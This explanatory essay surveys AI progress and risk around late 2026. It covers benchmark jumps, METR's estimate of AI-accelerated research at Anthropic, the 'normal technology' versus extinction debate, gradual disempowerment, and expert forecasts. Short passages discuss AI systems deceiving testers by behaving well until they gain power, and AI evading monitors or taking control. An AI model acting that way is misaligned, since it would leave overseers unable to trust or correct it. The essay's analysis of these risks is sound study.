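On some tests, AI models have gone from almost complete failure to success within months. In ARC-AGI-3, a model is put in unfamiliar, game-like environments and must work out the rules. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets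 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

A rise like this can come from regular improvement. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step halves every two months, the chance of finishing the task changes as follows:

| Months from the start | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% |
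| 2 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.63% | 53% |
| 8 | 0.31% | 73% |

The error rate falls by the same proportion every two months, yet the score rises from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months. Aeroplanes crossed a similar threshold when their range exceeded the width of the Atlantic. The numbers in the table are invented, and they don't prove that ARC-AGI-3 scores rose for this reason. Models may also have acquired a new way of exploring, or developers may have trained them on similar games.

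Famous mathematical problems have an even sharper threshold, because a proof that almost works doesn't count. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196*, from the newsletter thezvi. A slightly weaker system, or the same system with a hundred agents instead of 10,000, might have produced only failed attempts. We therefore can't infer from these dates how much the models improved that autumn.

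One of the autumn's results can be compared with earlier ones on a numerical scale. Multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians had spent decades trying to lower ω. Volker Strassen lowered it to 2.81 in 1969, and it had fallen to about 2.3755 by 1990 and 2.3713 by 2024. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25, which OpenAI published in October 2026. It also describes OpenAI's proof, from November, that no method can have a lower exponent.

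The fall from 2.3713 to 2.25 equals about 15 years of progress at the average rate since 1969, and about a thousand years at the rate since 1990. At either rate, AI produced a discontinuity in mathematics, but no known measure of AI itself has jumped by even one year's worth of progress.

### AI in AI research

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that speed up the design of better machines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at whether this has begun. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

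METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This faster growth makes it harder to dismiss Mythos Preview as a lucky exception.

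The estimate depends on how the data are analyzed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that the scores of Anthropic's early models understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later growth. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

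The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is even less certain. METR guessed a majority, perhaps 80%, by October 2026, though it thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't the cause. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because companies can spend more on staff and experiments as well as on training compute.

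Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such self-reports are unreliable, and Todd cites an earlier METR study in which programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Even if the figure were right, progress wouldn't be 12 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and share a limited supply of chips. Anthropic had estimated in the spring that a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress less than twice as fast.

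Records of actual work partly support a smaller gain. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that AI at least doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

An explosion of the kind Good described would take more than a single doubling of the pace, because faster research would have to keep producing still faster research. For now, people mostly direct the work and use AI as an assistant. METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident of its final view.

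Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing the details could show others how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

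### Research that a computer can't mark

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, but much of research is deciding what to try. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can't choose a worthwhile experiment may still speed up research by running the ones people choose.

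Naam makes a broader objection. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who don't know the particular project, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the extrapolated horizons about three or four times as long as Naam's estimates.

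He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in the extrapolations. If that continues, the gap between tests and ordinary work will widen. But the data cover only a few months at one company, and people may give AI harder and vaguer assignments as it improves, which would hide some of its progress.

### Points without a natural size

Every claim that AI progress has jumped or sped up assumes that equal differences in score mean equal improvements in capability. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI meets this condition. One degree Celsius is the same difference anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 135 on an AI index is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 155. The scores may rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another.

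The same progress can look steady on Epoch's index and accelerating on METR's time horizon. By a rule of thumb that Naam cites, five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If a series of models gains five points every few months, its progress is a straight line when plotted in points but an exponential curve when plotted in hours. Steady progress could also appear to speed up when models reach harder benchmarks, if those benchmarks happen to give more points for the same real improvement.

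Separate measures of AI capability sped up at about the same time, which is the best evidence that the acceleration is real. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. The two measures use different units and come from different organisations, so a quirk in one wouldn't explain a change in the other. Reasoning models also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the measurements, since developers changed how they trained models in the same year.

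This reply is convincing about when the change happened but much less so about how large it was, because 90% and 40% are far apart. The measures also aren't fully independent, since both draw heavily on tasks with checkable answers, and developers were training their models for such tasks.

Some comparisons avoid this objection. If one company's new model matches the score a rival reached six months earlier, stretching the scale doesn't change the six-month gap, because the gap depends only on the order of the scores. The five-month lead of Mythos Preview is less certain. No earlier Anthropic model had scored as high, so calculating the lead requires extending the old trend beyond the existing data, and the result depends on the choice of scale.

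Todd prefers to watch revenue, which has a natural unit and is hard to fake. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing by a factor of 8 a year in early 2026. But over the longer run, OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three or four a year and Anthropic's by about ten. Total revenue growth can therefore speed up even if neither company's growth rate changes, as in Mokyr's calculation about cotton mills.

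## Arguments for comparing AI with the internet, and with extinction

People who compare AI with the internet and people who compare it with extinction can agree on how AI's capabilities will grow over time. They disagree about what follows once a company builds a very capable system, especially about whether everyone else will still be able to decide what happens next.

### AI as a normal technology

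The best-known case for the comparison with the internet is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they expect AI to matter as much as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that it will change society the way earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their argument has three premises:

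1. AI helps or harms people mainly when they use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Where mistakes are costly, people adopt AI slowly, because organisations have to test it and rearrange their work around it.
3. People can limit what an AI system is able to do, even if they can't be sure what it will try to do.

They conclude that AI's largest effects will take decades, and that people will stay in control throughout.

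One of their examples of slow adoption is a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test the next tool for longer. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because their makers had to learn from driving on real roads and could expand only as fast as safety allowed.

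Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling AI with ordinary engineering methods. A company can give an AI system access only to the files its task requires, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they doubt that it will be much more capable than people who use it.

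Narayanan compares AI with the internet in his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Most office work now depends on the internet, which would have sounded crazy when the internet was new. Yet by his account, it had a small effect on productivity, and it devastated some professions but gave most workers a useful tool. These changes took a few decades, and he expects generative AI to follow the same course.

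AI is furthest along in programming. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides the job roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other two-thirds would remain, so the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast. Mounk asked what would stop AI from taking over the rest within ten years, a question we can't answer with employment figures from 2026.

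### How the argument changed by 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers readers who took "normal" to mean dull. It also warns against confusing a technology's release with its diffusion. OpenAI could offer reasoning models to ChatGPT's users overnight, but almost a year later fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

The guide also explains why AI feels faster than the internet did. People who got dial-up connections in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall and practised at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so everyone has to decide straight away whether to use it, even if most decide not to. The historian Lee Vinsel was blunter in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), calling people's adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

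The two authors have changed their position on self-improving AI. They first held that their argument would survive any acceleration in AI research, because putting the results to use would still be slow. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

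That September, Narayanan wrote that automating every research task would not produce an intelligence explosion, because people would still do the essential work that nobody can specify in advance. But he added that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could break human control, and he called it a better target for regulation than computing power. These qualifications make the position more plausible, but also less of an answer to people whose main fear is a closed loop.

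Computer security is a hard case for the argument from slow adoption, since criminals don't need an institution's approval to use a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI is normal. As they read him, Thompson accepts their view of jobs but is far more worried about attacks. They base their confidence about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders instead of on slow adoption.

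Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into software. They point out that tools for finding security flaws had been superhuman for years. Fuzzers, for example, bombard software with unexpected inputs until something breaks, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems.

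This precedent fits finding flaws better than exploiting them. A fuzzer reports a crash, and a skilled person usually has to work out how to turn it into a break-in. Mythos Preview stood out at that second task. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that the earlier transition was rough, when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They want governments to spend money on those defences, because restricting the best models would gain only a few months before others caught up.

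### Print, markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all much older than the internet. Each of these lets people use knowledge that others have gathered, often by leaving out most of the detail. The price of copper condenses what thousands of miners and manufacturers know into one number, and a tax form reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes. A language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing into something people can query. Farrell and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to treat such models as early forms of intelligent agents.

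Print and markets remade whole societies, so comparing AI with them doesn't minimize its importance. The comparison directs attention to who controls the technology and whose knowledge is lost when it is summarized.

The comparison with earlier technologies fits how developers train a model better than it fits what companies now build from one. A printing press stops when its operator leaves, whereas an AI agent can choose its own intermediate steps towards a goal and keep working for hours. Bureaucracies also pursue goals, but comparing AI with them is much less reassuring. Bureaucracies have organised deportations that many of their own clerks would never have chosen, even though the work depended on people who could refuse.

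### Adoption without the waiting

The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. They think slow institutions are a poor guide to how fast people will adopt AI. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion just types a question.

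Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap is so wide that the two surveys can't have measured the same thing, and neither can support a firm claim about how fast medicine is changing.

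AI also differs from electricity in that it can help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and help train the staff. Alexander and colleagues expect superintelligent systems to persuade officials to cut red tape as well. How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. AI can relieve a shortage of skilled labour, but it can't shorten a two-year drug trial meant to show how patients are doing after two years.

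In Alexander and colleagues' scenario, AI companies, governments and armed forces are the adopters who matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because they think it needs separate analysis. This leaves a large gap in their argument that people will stay in control, because an army at war has stronger reasons than a hospital to hand decisions to AI quickly.

The two sides disagree less about sudden jumps than their titles suggest. Alexander and colleagues agree that AI will probably take over AI research gradually. They forecast a continuous curve that becomes extremely steep, and compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but too steep to ski safely.

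*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about diffusion but argues that slow change can still differ in kind from anything before it. It says that earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI can do both itself, and that people never had to worry about a machine like the loom having goals. Narayanan foresees AI to which a chief executive could hand most big decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that this is nothing like the internet.

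Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a person with AI is still the right unit of comparison. Chess is a reason not to rely on this. After Deep Blue defeated him, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of people and computers, and for years many players thought such teams were better than computers alone. According to the LessWrong essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because, unlike most work, it rewards fast calculation.

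They also made two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that both are already failing, and cites a Forecasting Research Institute estimate that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. The evidence on persuasion is a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents.

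Neither result refutes the predictions yet. Matching the best forecasters isn't outperforming them, and people who change their minds in a debate don't have to give anything up. But if models clearly outperform teams of top forecasters, a prediction that Narayanan and Kapoor chose as a test of their own view will have proved wrong.

### The argument that AI could kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the extinction argument most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It can be set out in four steps:

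1. Companies will build AI systems far more capable than humans at science, planning and persuasion.
2. Developers won't be able to give those systems the goals they intend.
3. Systems with other goals will take control, because people could switch them off or compete with them for resources.
4. Once in control, the systems will leave humans without what they need to live.

The argument for extinction depends on all four steps, so people who disagree moderately about each step can disagree widely about the conclusion. If each step has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each has a 50% chance, the result is 6%.

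**Capability.** The best objection is that AI may not improve itself fast enough to get so far ahead. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On a simple reading, a loop five times too weak turns each unit of progress into another 0.2 units, then 0.04, and so on. The total is 1.25 units, so self-improvement would add a useful 25% to progress without causing an explosion.

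If Naam is right, people will have more time to prepare. But the extinction argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than humans, whether or not this happens suddenly. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay and is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, still expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own objection, that intelligence has no single scale, is weaker. Alexander and colleagues reply that size has no single scale either, since one thing can be longer and another heavier, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person.

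Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, so they can't be sure what goals they have produced. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception.

The comparison leaves out that developers can test a model, look inside it and train it again, an important check that natural selection lacked. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would be taken out of use long before anyone trusted it with something important.

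This answer works for a clumsy system, but a system that understood it was being tested might behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. Engineers usually solve such problems by learning from small failures, and nobody has shown that deceptive systems will fail in small ways first.

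**Control.** An AI system can do little with a brilliant plan if it can't access bank accounts, laboratories or its own controls. People can also put several layers of defence around it and use other AI systems to watch it.

Alexander and colleagues agree that such measures help while AI is close to human level, but doubt that they would work against AI that is much more capable. They point out that spy agencies use good locks but also try to make sure their employees aren't working for the enemy. The dispute about control therefore depends largely on the one about capability. It also depends on how much access people give AI systems, and owners have a reason to give more, since a system that can do less is usually worth less to them.

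**Extinction.** An AI could take control without killing everyone. With vast industrial power, it could leave humans a small share of the planet and give up little by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system indifferent to people would have no reason to give up even a little, just as builders rarely spare an anthill. But a system trained on human writing might care about people slightly, which could be enough for it to spare them. The step from loss of control to extinction therefore seems the least certain in the argument. Without it, extinction no longer follows, though permanent loss of control would still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

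Narayanan and Kapoor call the whole danger "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements removed the worry. Alexander and colleagues compare this attitude with that of people who in early March 2020 thought a global pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. The asteroid example also supports taking speculative risks seriously, because astronomers settled the matter by continuing to observe it.

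### Slow routes to a permanent loss

People could also lose control without AI systems trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need them as workers and customers, which gives both some reason to serve them. If AI systems take over most of these roles, that reason will weaken. For example, if a government that now gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages got it from a few AI companies in 2060, a general strike would no longer threaten its main source of revenue. Some states that live on oil revenue already neglect their citizens for a similar reason.

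These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for rules that favour more automation, and people who get their news and companionship from AI may not object. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, much as a student who quits TikTok while friends stay on it loses touch with them.

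Workers in the nineteenth century won the vote and safer factories while industry was transforming their lives, partly because employers and armies needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that source of power. This would weaken the objection that people would still have votes and property, and could stop the process at any time over several decades.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is an open takeover by an uncontrollable AI. In an accumulative one, lesser harms such as manipulation, insecure software and distrust gradually weaken a society, until a shock it would once have survived destroys it permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned about slow harms, but they worry more about ordinary capitalism than about attackers. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential.

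Their doubt about accumulative risk is reasonable. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars, so Kasirzadeh needs to explain why this collapse would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues have a better explanation, which is that people who have lost their bargaining power have also lost the usual means of regaining it.

### Speed and recovery

The table below separates how fast a change happens from whether people can recover from it. "Recover" here means that people still have the power to correct what went wrong, even if they can't restore everything they lost.

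| | People can recover | People can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | The "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and regained most of the loss the same afternoon | An AI system takes control within months, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear |
| **Slow** | The internet, which closed many local newspapers over two decades but left governments able to regulate it and people able to found new ones | Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over several decades |

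Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption supports putting AI in the lower row. But gradual disempowerment is in that row too, so a gradual change isn't necessarily like the internet. To put AI in the left-hand column, they need their separate argument that people can control it.

Speed still affects recovery, because slow change usually gives people more chances to notice and correct mistakes. After the flash crash, regulators introduced new cut-offs to halt trading. They could do this because the crash had not damaged their authority or the businesses whose shares were traded. Slow change is most dangerous when it weakens the people or institutions that would have to correct it.

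### One lifetime in three thousand

Freddie deBoer argues against both AI utopias and AI catastrophes without relying on any facts about AI. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, he asks how likely it is that anyone now alive happens to live in the most important period of human history. He assumes that humanity will last 300,000 years and that a long life takes up 100 of them. He gives the share as ".33%", but 100 ÷ 300,000 is 0.033%, or one in 3,000, which makes his argument look ten times stronger.

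In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander replies that the calculation works only for events that are equally likely in any century, such as asteroid strikes. Nobody could have invented nuclear weapons in 184,500 BC. Other events depend on how many people are alive or how fast technology is advancing, and he gives different odds for these:

| What the event depends on | Share that falls within a present-day lifetime |
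|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.03% |
| Number of people | About 7% |
| Technical and economic progress | About 15% |

The 7% is the share of all humans ever born who are alive now. The 15% is Alexander's rough guess from several measures. One is world output, which has tripled in deBoer's lifetime, from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year. Alexander estimates that this is about 20% of all growth so far in proportional terms.

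That figure depends on where the count begins. A 20% share implies that output started at about half a trillion dollars a year. If the count begins with a million people living on $500 a year each, output has grown 240,000-fold, and a tripling is about 9% of that growth in proportional terms. That is still about 270 times deBoer's corrected figure.

Two past changes, farming and industry, were large enough to count as what Robin Hanson would call a new growth mode. If each such change has a 15% chance of falling within a lifetime like ours, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85², or 28%, which Alexander rounds to 30%. He is less sure how to treat the end of the world. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have been alive to see it, but that isn't the chance that it will end. Trillions of people may still be born, which would make today's population a tiny share of all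 humans.

DeBoer is right that people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time, and this is a good reason to demand strong evidence from anyone who announces a turning point. But such evidence, if it exists, outweighs low starting odds. Suppose someone accepts a one in 3,000 chance that this is the most important period, then learns something that is a thousand times more likely if it is than if it isn't. The probability rises to 25%. The conclusion therefore depends on how strong the evidence about AI is, which nobody can determine by dividing a lifetime by the length of history.

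### What a reference class can settle

Much of this dispute is about which past cases to compare AI with. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the precedents include steam and electricity, which spread slowly and could not intend to kill anyone. If it is more like a new and more capable species, they include the Neanderthals, who disappeared after *Homo sapiens* reached Europe. If the comparison is with past predictions of doom, every prediction that humans would be extinct by now has been wrong. AI fits all three descriptions to some degree, and we can't tell from the past which similarity matters.

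Even a well-chosen class can't rule out a modest risk if it has few members. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies in history, and none has caused human extinction. A standard rule for such cases, due to Laplace, puts the chance that the next one will cause it at 1 ÷ (24 + 2), or about 4%. This only shows that 24 cases are too few to rule out such a risk. It isn't a sensible estimate of the risk from AI, because the rule ignores everything we know about how these technologies work.

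Past cases are a better guide when their causes still apply. Companies that adopt AI have to reorganise their work, as factory owners did with electric motors. Electricity is therefore good evidence that AI will take time to transform most workplaces, at least while people do most of the reorganising. But people kept control of electric motors because a motor has no plans of its own. If AI systems come to pursue goals over long periods, that reason won't apply to them, however slowly they spread.

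Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, they write that there is "no useful reference class" for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. This doesn't undermine their argument that economic change will be slow, but it does mean that the calm history of electricity can't show that the risk of catastrophe is low.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, several industry leaders joined a call to slow down. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) links that call to growing fears that AI could evade human control.

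These appeals show that fear of losing control is common among the people building the systems, but this is weak evidence that the fear is correct. Talk of self-improving AI can also help a company attract investors. Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

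People with very different expectations of AI agree that humans should oversee its development. Narayanan wants regulators to watch for AI development that runs without people. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), thinks fear of self-improvement has become exaggerated but supports laws to keep humans in practical control of how companies develop AI. Alexander and colleagues, who expect the loop to close within ten years, have even more reason to want human oversight.

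## Expert surveys, forecasts and wagers

Researchers can't determine from the history of technology which past cases AI most resembles, so some ask large groups of informed people for probabilities. Since 2025, several hundred forecasters have placed AI on a scale where the internet has a fixed position, so readers can easily see how many expect AI to matter more than the internet.

### From Post-it notes to a new epoch

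Nate Silver, an American statistician known for forecasting elections, introduced the Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024). It ranks inventions by their effect on society, from level 1, an idea that never leaves someone's head, to level 10. A leading brand of windscreen wipers reaches level 5, and effects on wider society begin at level 6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes Silver's definitions, which for the upper levels come to this:

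| Level | What an invention must do | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Compete for technology of the year, with some effects beyond its own field | Post-it notes at the bottom, the video recorder near the top |
| 7 | Rank among the leading inventions of a decade and measurably affect everyday life | Credit cards near the bottom, social media near the top |
| 8 | Compete for technology of the century and disrupt the whole of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
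| 9 | Change the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Begin a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking control from humans, or another "technological singularity" |

Silver admits that nuclear weapons are an odd case, because people in a well-defended country rarely notice them. He puts them at level 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. He puts the other inventions at that level for what they have already done, so the scale mixes past effects with possible future ones.

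Silver also calls the scale logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, with each level ten times as powerful as the one below and about a tenth as common. For earthquakes, "ten times" has a definite meaning, because a seismograph measures how far the ground moves. Nobody has a similar instrument for society, so we can't check whether electricity mattered ten times as much as credit cards. Rarity is easier to count, but Silver's examples don't fit it well, because three candidates for technology of the century (electricity, cars and the internet) reached the public within about 120 years.

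Mowshowitz polled his Twitter followers about some of the placings. Silver had put blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, at level 7, but in the poll it lost heavily to several inventions from level 6. Electricity easily beat cars and the internet, which Silver also put at level 8. Mowshowitz's followers aren't a representative sample. Still, if electricity mattered far more than the internet, a forecast that AI will reach level 8 covers a wide range of possible effects.

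### Where the experts put AI

The largest group to use the scale is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel's 339 experts as a mix of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology, is a co-author of the paper. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have proved unusually accurate at predicting world events.

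All three groups estimated AI's effect by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. These are the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where the average levels cover only people who answered both times:

| Group | Chance of level 8 | Chance of level 9 | Chance of level 10 | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
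|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | lower overall | lower overall | lower overall | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The experts therefore think AI is as likely to outrank the internet (24% + 11%) as to share its level (35%), and they give a 30% chance that it will matter less. In 2025 they had given a 32% chance to level 9 or above, while the public gave 22%.

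The rise since 2025 is modest. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest changed it by one level or less. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026, and level 8 replaced level 7 as the most common choice among superforecasters.

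The averages also treat the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which makes little sense on a scale without a unit. The percentages are safer because they depend only on the levels being in the right order.

The experts' 11% chance that AI reaches level 10 covers good outcomes as well as extinction. The panel's example of a level 10 event was the rise of humans, but an AI that ended most disease while people stayed in charge could also qualify. Mowshowitz writes that the result at this level would be either very good or very bad. Silver's chart shows the two as about equally likely, though Mowshowitz thinks the odds are worse. Applying Silver's split to the experts' answer gives about a 5.5% chance that AI reaches level 10 and turns out very badly, and people might survive some of those outcomes. The lower levels could also be dangerous, since an AI no more important than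 electricity could still help someone make a deadly virus.

### Separate questions about mass death

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people (over 800 million at today's population) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

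| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Nine-tenths of humanity could survive such a catastrophe, so the probability the experts give to extinction can't be higher than these figures and is probably much lower. But the question leaves out any permanent loss of control that kills few people, such as gradual disempowerment.

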